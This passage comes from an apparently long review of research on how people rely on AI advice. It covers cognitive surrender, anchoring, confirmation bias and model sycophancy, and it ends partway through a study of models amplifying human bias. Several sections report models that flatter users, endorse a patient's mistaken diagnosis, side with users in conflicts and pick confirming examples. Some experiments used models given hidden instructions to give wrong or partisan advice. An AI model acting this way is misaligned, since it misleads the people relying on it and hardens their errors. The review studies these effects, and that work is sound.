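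The experiments show that AI advice displaced people's knowledge as well as filling gaps in it. In the unpaid conditions, the number of correct answers fell by about two thirds when AI was available, so many people must have given up an answer they would have got right, and their confidence did not indicate that they had.

### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments at the Wharton School and online, 1,372 people attempted seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

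Participants with access to AI could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the model was instructed to be right and 31.5% when it was instructed to be wrong. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people without AI, and did not fall significantly among those who received more wrong advice.

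When participants opened the chat and the advice was wrong, their answer matched it 79.8% of the time. Many of them would have given that answer anyway, because it is the mistake people are most prone to make on their own. Participants did not give a first answer before consulting the model, so the figure does not show how often the advice changed their answer.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall, but participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If an unopened chat had no effect, accuracy fell by roughly 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) on the puzzles where they opened it. So for every 100 pieces of wrong advice that people saw, they followed about 80 but lost only about 27 right answers as a result. That is still a large effect, and it adds to a human bias, because the model gave the same wrong answer that the puzzles tend to draw from people.

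The outcomes also can't show how much people thought. Shaw and Nave classify each adoption of a wrong answer as surrender, which would include someone who reasoned carefully, reached the tempting answer and then saw the model confirm it. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*).

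People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed it less often. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate but did not clearly change how often they followed wrong advice.

In the third experiment, some participants received a bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed 92% of the right advice, compared with 88%. They had become better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than more suspicious of advice in general.

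Shaw and Nave did not test the bonus and the feedback separately. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, payment without feedback raised the accuracy of people with AI by only 5 to 7 percentage points. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback without payment cut the unhelpful advisor's success by about 27 points. Feedback seems to matter more than payment, but the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and the payments were small.

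### Noticing a steady bias

Feedback should be especially useful against bias, because a biased model keeps making similar errors. Schemmer and colleagues note that people can learn to identify systematic errors but not random ones. Suppose a teacher learns the official marks for five essays and finds that the model marked them 22, 18, 21, 19 and 20 points too high. She can expect its next mark to be about 20 points too high. If the errors were instead −20, +18, +22, −21 and +1, she would know that the model is unreliable, but not whether its next mark will be too high or too low.

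A marker who can't see the official marks can compare the model's marks only with her own. If hers are 10 too high, a model whose marks are 20 too high will seem 10 too generous, and an unbiased model will seem 10 too harsh. A model with exactly her bias will seem unbiased. Users are therefore least likely to notice a model's bias when they share it.

People who notice errors do not always change their behaviour either. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants recognised that the unhelpful advisor had been wrong more often than the helpful one, but they switched to its answer just as often. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still accepted its answer 61% of the time. Glickman and Sharot's participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

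When people do react to a bias, they may overreact. If a model's marks are always about 20 too high, the teacher's best response is to subtract 20 and keep using them. If she instead gives the marks less weight, she reduces the bias but also makes less use of the information in them about which essays are better.

The same applies to categories. Imagine 60 patients, of whom 20 have dengue, 20 influenza and 20 a cold. A tool diagnoses dengue in all 20 dengue patients and in 20 of the others, and correctly diagnoses the remaining 20. Half of its dengue diagnoses are wrong, but all of its influenza and cold diagnoses are right. A user who notices that the tool overdiagnoses dengue should question only its dengue diagnoses, because a user who stops trusting the tool altogether will also reject its correct diagnoses of influenza and colds.

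There is some evidence that people do this. Von Felten and colleagues found under-reliance on the screening tool they trained mostly on dengue. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the advisor's last answer was right for half of the participants. The difference between how far true and false arguments shifted people's confidence was 28 points less favourable to the true ones after a run of wrong advice than after a run of right advice. This result was only just statistically significant, and there was no clear effect on how often people switched.

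More specific information may help users avoid both mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to false information from AI systems. General warnings that a chatbot can make errors had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately across three kinds of task. The reviewers caution that there are few such studies, and that most measure only whether people relied on the answer, not whether they doubted or checked it.

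## Anchoring on a model's answer

A user who moves towards a model's answer may be anchoring on it or making sensible use of it. To tell which, an experimenter has to compare the weight the user gave the answer with the weight the model's accuracy justifies.

### How much weight is justified

For numerical estimates, the justified weight is again r / (1 + r), but r is now the model's actual precision relative to the user's, rather than the user's estimate of it. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. Suppose a nurse's predictions of hospital stays are typically off by 4 days and a model's by 2. The variances are 16 and 4, so r is 4, and the nurse should move 0.8 of the way to the model's prediction. A nurse who moves only halfway underuses the model. If the typical errors were swapped, the justified weight would be 0.2, and moving halfway would be anchoring. The calculation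 assumes that neither the nurse nor the model is biased and that their errors are unrelated.

For choices between two categories, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, proposed a test based on Bayes' theorem. In a simplified form, it is:

odds after advice = odds from the user's own evidence × (odds from the model's answer)^β

A user with β = 1 gives the model's answer the weight its accuracy justifies, and a user with β above 1 is anchoring, because they give it more weight than that.

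Suppose a user thinks a student has a 75% chance of passing a class, or odds of 3 to 1, but a model predicts that the student will fail. If the model is right 85% of the time, its answer counts as odds of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favour of failing. That outweighs the user's 3 to 1, so the user should switch. If the model is right only 66.5% of the time, its answer counts as about 2 to 1, and the user should still predict a pass. A user with β = 2 would treat those 2 to 1 odds as 4 to 1 and switch anyway.

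The same switch can therefore be sensible or mistaken, depending on the model's accuracy. It can also be both, if the user has good reason to believe the model is right 85% of the time and it isn't.

### Flipped predictions

Rastogi and colleagues created this situation on purpose. They recruited 47 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to use facts such as absences and past failures to predict whether students would pass. They told participants that a simple statistical model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases that matched that figure, but the model was only 66.5% accurate on new cases. They also flipped eight of the model's correct predictions in the 36 test cases, so the predictions participants saw were right only 58.3% of the time.

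Participants had 10 to 25 seconds for each case. On the flipped cases, they disagreed with the model 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. The researchers concluded that extra time reduces anchoring, although the trend was only just statistically significant.

Rushed participants may instead have followed the model more often because they had good reason to. People with 10 seconds learn less from the student's record than people with 25, so their own judgment is less reliable, and even a user who weighed everything correctly would give the model more weight. A comparison group with the same time limits but no model would have shown how much people's own judgment improved with time.

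A second experiment, with 479 people, did include a group without the model, but that group had only 25 seconds per case. Participants saw three useful facts about each student that were withheld from the model. Some groups had a fixed or random time limit. Others had more time when the model's confidence was low, and one of those groups also saw whether the confidence was low or high.

| Group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the model was wrong and its confidence low |
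|---|---|---|
| No model | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Fixed time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same, with confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The model alone was right about 60% of the time. Its wrong predictions hurt people's accuracy a lot, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so its right predictions must have helped about as much. Extra time did little by itself. Telling people that the model was unsure seems to have helped more, although the experiment only tested this together with extra time.

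### Is following the advice a bias?

*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) objects to calling this anchoring because participants acted sensibly on the information they had. Collins argues that the stated 85% accuracy gave them a strong and reasonable prior belief in the model, which the practice cases then confirmed. To avoid any loss when the model was wrong, they would have had to ignore it completely on those cases, which they could not identify. Collins points out that the changes that reduced reliance on wrong advice also reduced reliance on right advice.

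This is a convincing criticism of these experiments. Someone who is right 62% of the time has little reason to overrule a model that appears to be right 85% of the time. Participants might still have given the model more weight than 85% accuracy justified, but they never gave a first answer, so there is no way to calculate the weight they should have given it.

The objection does not make the resulting decisions any better. A user who reasonably trusts a model whose accuracy has been exaggerated still takes on its errors, and if those errors lean one way, the joint decision becomes more biased. The objection does change the remedy. An honest accuracy figure should help a misinformed user, but a user who is anchoring will give the model too much weight even with the right figure.

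Collins argues that people usually anchor on models too little. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which some participants could modify a forecasting model's estimates. Those who could adjust each estimate by a limited amount did about as well as the model, while those who could change ten of the estimates did worse. This result supports his claim where the model is clearly better than the user, but it can't establish a general rule, because people should give less weight to a less accurate model.

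More recent work still tends to treat the weight itself as evidence of anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts gave an AI's estimates an average weight of 0.51 and describes this as moderate anchoring. By the formula above, 0.51 is almost exactly right if the AI is as precise as the experts, too high if it is less precise, and too low if it is more precise. The study also found a stronger pull towards the AI under time pressure, which has the same two explanations as Rastogi and colleagues' result.

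### First impressions of a model

Users often have no figure for a model's accuracy and must judge the model from experience. If they give early experience more weight than later experience, they can anchor on their first impression of the model as well as on its individual answers.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, tested this with an AI tool that searched cooking videos for actions and ingredients. The 110 students in their analysis used the tool to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Half the students began with the rules that suited the tool, and half began with the others.

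Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first later underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. Explanations of the tool's answers did not remove either effect. They made students more confident in predicting what the tool would recognise, but students were right about 60% of the time with or without them.

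The mistakes are not clear evidence of anchoring, because a student who has seen a tool succeed four times has some reason to trust it the fifth time. The underestimates are better evidence, because students gave them after checking all the rules, when the order should no longer have mattered. But students chose their own searches, and those who started with a bad impression may have seen less of what the tool could do.

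An earlier experiment by the same group, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), found that early errors reduced trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system's answers. The systems studied were older and had fixed strengths and weaknesses. A user of a current chatbot may carry an impression of one version over to the next, even though it makes different mistakes.

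### Experts who see a model's labels

Many jobs have no correct answer to compare with the model's, which makes anchoring especially hard to identify. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyse interviews about AI policy in India, with and without suggestions from GPT-4.

The experts first drew up lists of topics. Two worked alone and found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into a list of 27. The other two received GPT-4's list of 22 topics and mostly grouped or deleted its entries instead of adding their own, ending with a combined list of 12. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of the five, civil society advocacy, accounted for 16.4% of the topic coverage in the first set of interviews.

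Next, each expert labelled the paragraphs of one interview without suggestions and another with GPT-4's labels displayed. Average agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 43.9% without its labels and 71.5% with them. The difference ranged from about 3 to 55 percentage points across experts, though each expert's two interviews also differed. Among the three experts with usable timing data, average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute when the labels were displayed.

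Choi and colleagues conclude that the labels anchored the experts, since the labels were the only thing that changed. But useful labels would also have increased agreement. To distinguish anchoring from useful help, the researchers would need to know how good GPT-4's labels were, and they could only compare them with the work of individual experts, who may disagree with each other too. Labels from several unaided experts for each interview would have been a better standard.

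The topic lists are more worrying than the labels because an expert can check a suggested label against the paragraph, but a missing topic leaves nothing to check. Each group had only two experts, so the difference could reflect who was in each group. Still, the five missing topics show what a user could lose by starting from a model's list.

### When the model is anchored too

Sometimes a model's advice is itself anchored on a number the user supplied. Huang and colleagues found anchoring of 0.34 in GPT-4o and 0.28 in DeepSeek-R1, using the measure that gave 0.36 for the wheel of fortune. People typically score 0.4 to 0.6. GPT-4o anchored more often when the question asked it to compare its answer with the number (37% of questions) than when the number was irrelevant (13%). None of the remedies the researchers tried removed the effect. They selected questions that tended to produce anchoring,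 so everyday questions may produce less.

A model could pass such an anchor back to the user. As a rough example, suppose a nurse expects a patient to stay 12 days, and a model that saw only the patient's record would predict 8. The nurse mentions the 12 days when asking for advice, and the model moves 0.34 of the way towards that estimate, to about 9.4. If the nurse then moves halfway to the advice, the final prediction is 10.7 days, instead of the 10 it would have been with advice of 8. The measured weight on advice is still 0.5, but the nurse has moved only a third of the way to the model's independent prediction. The nurse may also take the closer agreement as support for the original estimate.

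A model can be right to shift its answer toward an experienced nurse's estimate, because that estimate contains information. The mistake is to count that information twice, once in the nurse's own estimate and again in the model's advice.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a trial in which 70 US clinicians used a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Some clinicians saw the model's analysis first. Others wrote their own answers first and pasted them in with the case, and the model had instructions to ignore those answers while forming its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, but only 3% when it had gone first.

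The 3% figure also shows that clinicians were not simply copying the model. Just after reading its five suggested diagnoses, they almost always included at least one of their own.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking users to answer before they see advice is the most obvious protection against anchoring on it, and the order in which people see information can matter a lot. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people in the United States descriptions of four Amazon products. Participants then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. The researchers had rewritten the summaries to make them clearly positive or negative. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after each step.

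On average, the AI summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its direction when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in both positions. Adding the shifts together suggests that the summary had more effect on the final rating when it came first, a difference that the information alone can't justify, since everyone had read the same kinds of information by then.

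People did not always recognise the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had moved them more, and the opposite happened in only about 5%. However, someone can recognise that a source influenced them and still reasonably call it unhelpful because it misled them.

When professionals answer before seeing a model's answer, good advice influences them less, and so does bad advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a diagnosis first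 did not make them slower. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, yet seeing its answers from the start improved their performance only marginally, because they also accepted more of its mistakes.

Whether answering first improves accuracy depends on who is right when the user and the model disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 two-option questions, and answering first reduces how often the user switches from 60% to 40%, for right and wrong advice alike. If the model is right on 70 of the questions, the user misses 14 corrections and avoids 6 mistakes, for a net loss of 8 right answers. If the model is right on only 30, the user gains 8. When the model is usually better than its user, answering first improves accuracy only if it prevents more switches to wrong answers than to right ones.

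Everett and colleagues' trial fits this pattern, though not conclusively. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the model's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The model alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on the measure. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

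In this comparison, the clinicians who answered first also received advice from a model that had read their answers, so their lower scores may be due to less independent advice rather than their own reluctance to change. A user can avoid this problem by writing down an answer first and giving the model only the case. Answering first did have a benefit in the trial, because it showed when the model did harm. After clinicians saw the model's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

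Users may also dislike designs that reduce over-reliance on AI. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. These reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

The protection can also disappear if the model generates an argument against the user's answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some people answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They over-relied on the AI about as much as people who read an ordinary explanation of its choice. The researchers suggest that the comparison made the AI more persuasive. A chatbot can generate that kind of argument whenever a user tells it their first answer.

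## Confirmation bias between a user and a model

Confirmation bias can enter an AI-assisted decision in two ways. In selective weighting, the user gives more weight to advice that fits what they already think. In sycophancy, the model's advice shifts towards what the user already thinks, so it repeats the user's belief but looks like independent support. Sycophancy can therefore mislead even a user who weighs evidence correctly.

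### Selective weighting

Suppose the teacher who gives essays 10 marks too many takes advice from a model that is unbiased but inaccurate. Half of its marks are 20 too high and half are 20 too low. She gives the advice a weight of 0.8 when it is too high, because it fits her impression that the essay is good, and 0.1 when it is too low:

advice 20 too high: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = +18

advice 20 too low: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = +7

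Her joint bias is the average, +12.5, which is larger than her own bias of +10 and the model's bias of zero. If she had always given the advice her average weight of 0.45, her joint bias would have been +5.5. The other 7 marks come from the covariance between her weights and the advice.

Advice can still improve a user's decision when she weights it selectively. The high marks are 10 above the teacher's and the low marks are 30 below, so her bias grows only if she gives the high marks more than three times the weight of the low ones. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, her joint bias is +8.5, so the advice still helps her, but less than it would have with a constant weight.

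The same pattern would appear if the teacher had no preference for high marks but discounted any advice far from her first answer, because the low marks are also further from her own. Some discounting is reasonable, since a mark 30 away from a careful teacher's is more likely to be a mistake than one 10 away. Here it misleads her because her own marks are biased. An experimenter could separate preference from distance by placing the advice equally far above and below the first answer. If users still favoured one direction, distance could not be the reason.

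There is little direct evidence of how much real users' weights on agreeing and disagreeing values differ. The pathology experiment that compared these weights was too imprecise to establish the difference. People do seem to apply a similar double standard to arguments, trusting flawed ones more when they like the conclusion.

### Advice from the other side

If people strongly discounted advice that contradicted them, a partisan model would mainly influence users who already shared its politics. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* with 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans in the United States. Participants chatted with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while the rest got a neutral version.

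In one task, participants acted as a city mayor and divided funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They submitted a first budget to the model, discussed it, and then made a final one. The table shows the average change in each share, in percentage points, for participants whose model opposed their party.

| Participants | Model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
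|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | conservative | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans | liberal | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Democrats moved 8.4 points of the budget out of education and welfare, and Republicans moved the same amount into them. According to the paper's discussion section, people shifted even more when the model shared their politics, but in the paper's results these were the largest average changes in each party.

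The other task concerned obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Compared with people who used the neutral model, Democrats who used the conservative model became more supportive of conservative policies, and Republicans who used the liberal model became less supportive of them. The conservative model had no significant effect on Republicans' views of these policies, perhaps because they already supported them. The conservative model reduced support for liberal policies in both parties. The liberal model had no further effect on support for liberal policies, because the neutral model had already moved both parties in a liberal direction.

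Confirmation bias alone can't explain why these participants moved towards a model that opposed them, because it would lead people to ignore the model or become more committed to their original view. Participants may still have given opposing advice less weight, since the size of a movement depends on both that weight and the distance between the advice and the person's original view. Suppose a Democrat gives 60% of the budget to education and welfare, a conservative model recommends 30% and a liberal one recommends 65%. The Democrat would move 8.4 points if they gave the conservative model a weight of 0.28, but only 4 points if they gave the liberal model a weight of 0.8. Fisher and colleagues measured changes rather than weights, so their results rule out a confirmation bias strong enough to block opposing advice but not a weaker one.

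The budget task is the better test of the two because many participants probably had no firm beliefs about the obscure policies. About 81% of their first messages about those policies asked what the policy was. Of the participants who used a partisan model, 54% recognised that it was biased. The researchers found no sign that the model influenced these participants less, although the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Opposing advice can also be useful, as in experiments where partisan assistants improved people's evaluation of information.

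### How agreement can pass for evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when agreement is unwarranted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have measured it in very different ways. Some count how often a model accepts a false claim. Others count how often it takes the user's side in a personal conflict, supports the user's politics or fails to question the user's description of a situation.

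The measured rate of sycophancy depends heavily on how it is defined. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes a test in which three models answered mathematical and medical questions and were sycophantic in 58% of interactions. This figure includes cases in which the user was right and the model corrected itself. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases.

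A user who doesn't know a model is agreeing with them will count their own belief as evidence for itself. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that this can happen to a user with no confirmation bias at all. The user in their analysis follows Bayes' theorem but wrongly assumes the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of reality, when the chatbot has chosen them to fit the user's hypothesis.

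Suppose a manager thinks new software is equally likely to speed up office work or slow it down. If it speeds work up, 80% of offices that try it will report good results, and if it slows work down, only 20% will. Each good report should therefore multiply her odds that the software helps by 4, and each bad one should divide them by 4. She tells a chatbot that she suspects the software helps, then asks for ten examples. If the chatbot picks examples as though her suspicion were true, she will typically see eight good reports and two bad ones, which raise her odds from even to 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1.

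If she had suspected that the software slows work down, the same chatbot would have made her just as certain of that. Batista and Griffiths prove that such a chatbot leaves the average belief unchanged across users whose stated hypotheses follow their initial beliefs. Each user becomes more certain, but users as a group get no closer to the truth.

The experiment tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's number task, run by GPT-5.1. Participants saw 2, 4, 6 and proposed a rule, and the model then showed them another triple. They proposed a rule three times in all. The correct rule was that all three numbers were even. The table shows how many of those who gave a final answer found this rule.

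| How the model chose triples | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, except to validate the participant warmly | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

People did about as badly with GPT-5.1 when it had no special instructions as when it was told to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. They did much better with random triples. A lack of contradiction doesn't fully explain this, because the difference between confirming and contradicting people's guesses was not statistically significant, and triples chosen to contradict a guess led to fewer discoveries than random ones. A triple such as 2, 8, 14 contradicts "going up in twos" but still fits "going up in equal steps", so random triples may have eliminated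 more wrong rules at once.

### Patients who have already chosen a diagnosis

A user can also bias a model by emphasising some facts over others. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, studied this with 1,273 multiple-choice cases from a medical question set based on the US licensing exam. GPT-4o-mini played the patient. In standard consultations, the patient gave a balanced account of the case. In biased ones, the patient held on to a plausible wrong answer, emphasised the facts that fitted it and played down the others without omitting them. The model under test spoke with the patient for three rounds and then chose one of four answers.

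All six models were from 2024 or earlier. The table shows how often they were right, first in standard consultations and then in biased ones. For the last column, the same models held the conversation, but o1-mini, an early model built to reason at length, read the transcript and chose the answer.

| Model that spoke with the patient | Same model answered | o1-mini answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% → 73.8% | 85.2% → 72.8% |
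| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% → 65.8% | 81.0% → 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% → 47.5% | 77.8% → 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% → 48.5% | 78.5% → 67.3% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% → 25.0% | 78.5% → 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% → 35.5% | 78.3% → 65.8% |

In biased consultations, 81% of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's wrong answers and 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's matched the patient's mistaken belief. ChatGPT therefore endorsed the patient's mistake in about 61% of these consultations. Zuo and colleagues compare the shares of matching errors with the one third expected if errors fell randomly on the three wrong options. That benchmark is too low, because they chose the most tempting wrong option as the patient's belief, and the models would probably have favoured it anyway. The same models' errors in standard consultations would have been a better comparison. The falls in accuracy do not depend on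 this benchmark, and they show that the patient's account made the models' answers worse.

Instructions to the models did not help much. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects raised their accuracy in biased consultations by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, but telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions made four of the six less accurate.

Zuo and colleagues had more success with o1-mini, which they report recovered about 90% to 140% of the lost accuracy for every model except GPT-4o. Much of this recovery reflects o1-mini's greater general accuracy, because it also did better in standard consultations. When o1-mini chose the answer after another model had spoken with the patient, biased accounts still lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points. When o1-mini also held the conversation, accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. The patient's belief therefore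 seems to have damaged the conversation as well as the final choice, perhaps because the weaker models asked fewer useful questions.

The study included no real patients, so it measures how much a user's account can bias the advice, not what the user then decides. If the model repeats a patient's mistaken diagnosis, the patient loses a chance to be corrected, but testing whether they also become more convinced of it would require experiments on people.

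### More certain and more "in the right"

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The 1,083 American participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control. The model was instructed to validate the first group's views and challenge the second's, and it had no special instructions for the third. A control group discussed cats and dogs.

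Iyer reports that chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. Chatbots that disagreed with people made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

A more extreme view on gun control is not necessarily more mistaken, but when a chatbot makes both supporters and opponents more certain, the balance of evidence cannot justify both changes. The third experiment tested the chatbot's selective use of facts separately from its validation of users. Selective facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the chat more enjoyable. A chatbot that presents facts selectively could therefore entrench a user's view even if its tone were dry and it gave no compliments.

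People considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, but both kinds changed how extreme people's views were by similar amounts. The bias ratings alone would look like selective weighting. People can apparently call a chatbot biased and still move towards its position, as participants did in Fisher and colleagues' study.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts. They first gave eleven models requests for advice and other descriptions of people's behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

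Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live model. The table shows how much higher or lower the endorsed group's ratings were on seven-point scales.

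| Experiment | Being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of the endorsed group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the criticised group. The tone of the reply made no significant difference to these judgments. Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of its stated source in an experiment they added after their 2025 preprint. People rated the reply as less trustworthy when they believed an AI had written it, but the stated source made no significant difference to their judgments either.

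These differences are between endorsement and criticism, so they don't show how either group would have judged the conflict alone. If criticism lowered people's sense of being right by one point and endorsement had no effect, the live-chat result would look the same. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results show that it matters whether a model endorses or criticises, but they don't show that a sycophantic model compounds a user's bias in the sense defined earlier, which requires a comparison with the user alone.

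### Compared with no conversation

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and found the opposite of what most researchers expected. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without advice, after a chat of about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or after a chat with one of the same models instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

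The ordinary chatbots were sycophantic, with about 62% of the arguments they raised supporting the participant's leaning. Yet they brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without advice, the two groups' average decisions differed by 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbots reduced this gap by 0.22, about a fifth. The extra instruction raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%, and the gap was then about the same as without advice. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that sycophantic advice would widen the gap.

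Many of the tasks had no right answer, so a smaller gap does not prove that decisions improved. In the tasks that did have one, the ordinary chatbots improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. This suggests that at least some of the convergence was cancellation, with useful information outweighing the slant in how the chatbots presented it.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. If a friend praises everything you write, you can still learn something when the praise is fainter than usual. On this account, sycophancy does harm when there is more of it than the user expects. That would explain why the more sycophantic chatbots removed the benefit, and why people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. But frequent users may differ in other ways, so the second result is weaker evidence.

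Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbots in the experiment. Sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024.

Users also rated the more sycophantic chatbots as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. People preferred the sycophantic model in experiments by Rathje and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, but the alternative in those experiments challenged or criticised them. People may like agreement up to about the level that current models provide, and dislike both criticism and obvious flattery.

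The strength of the user's initial belief may also explain why the experiments differ. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were probably new to these decisions and had formed a leaning only minutes earlier, so they could learn something new even from a slanted chatbot. Someone describing a quarrel is usually more invested in their side of it, and the model's response is based only on their account. They have less to learn from the model and more to gain from being told they are right, so the convergence may not extend to personal conflicts.

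## Experiments in which biased models made people more biased

The clearest evidence that people can pick up a bias from a model comes from a study of 1,401 participants that Glickman and Sharot published in December 2024. Its main experiments used simple perceptual tasks, most with a known right answer, so the researchers could measure bias directly.

### From people to a network to new users

In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, with each group shown for half a second. They judged whether the faces in each group were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. This small bias shrank during the experiment, as the rate fell from 57% in the first block of trials to about 52%.

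The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups, half of which were again sad. The network classified 65% as "more sad", so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15.

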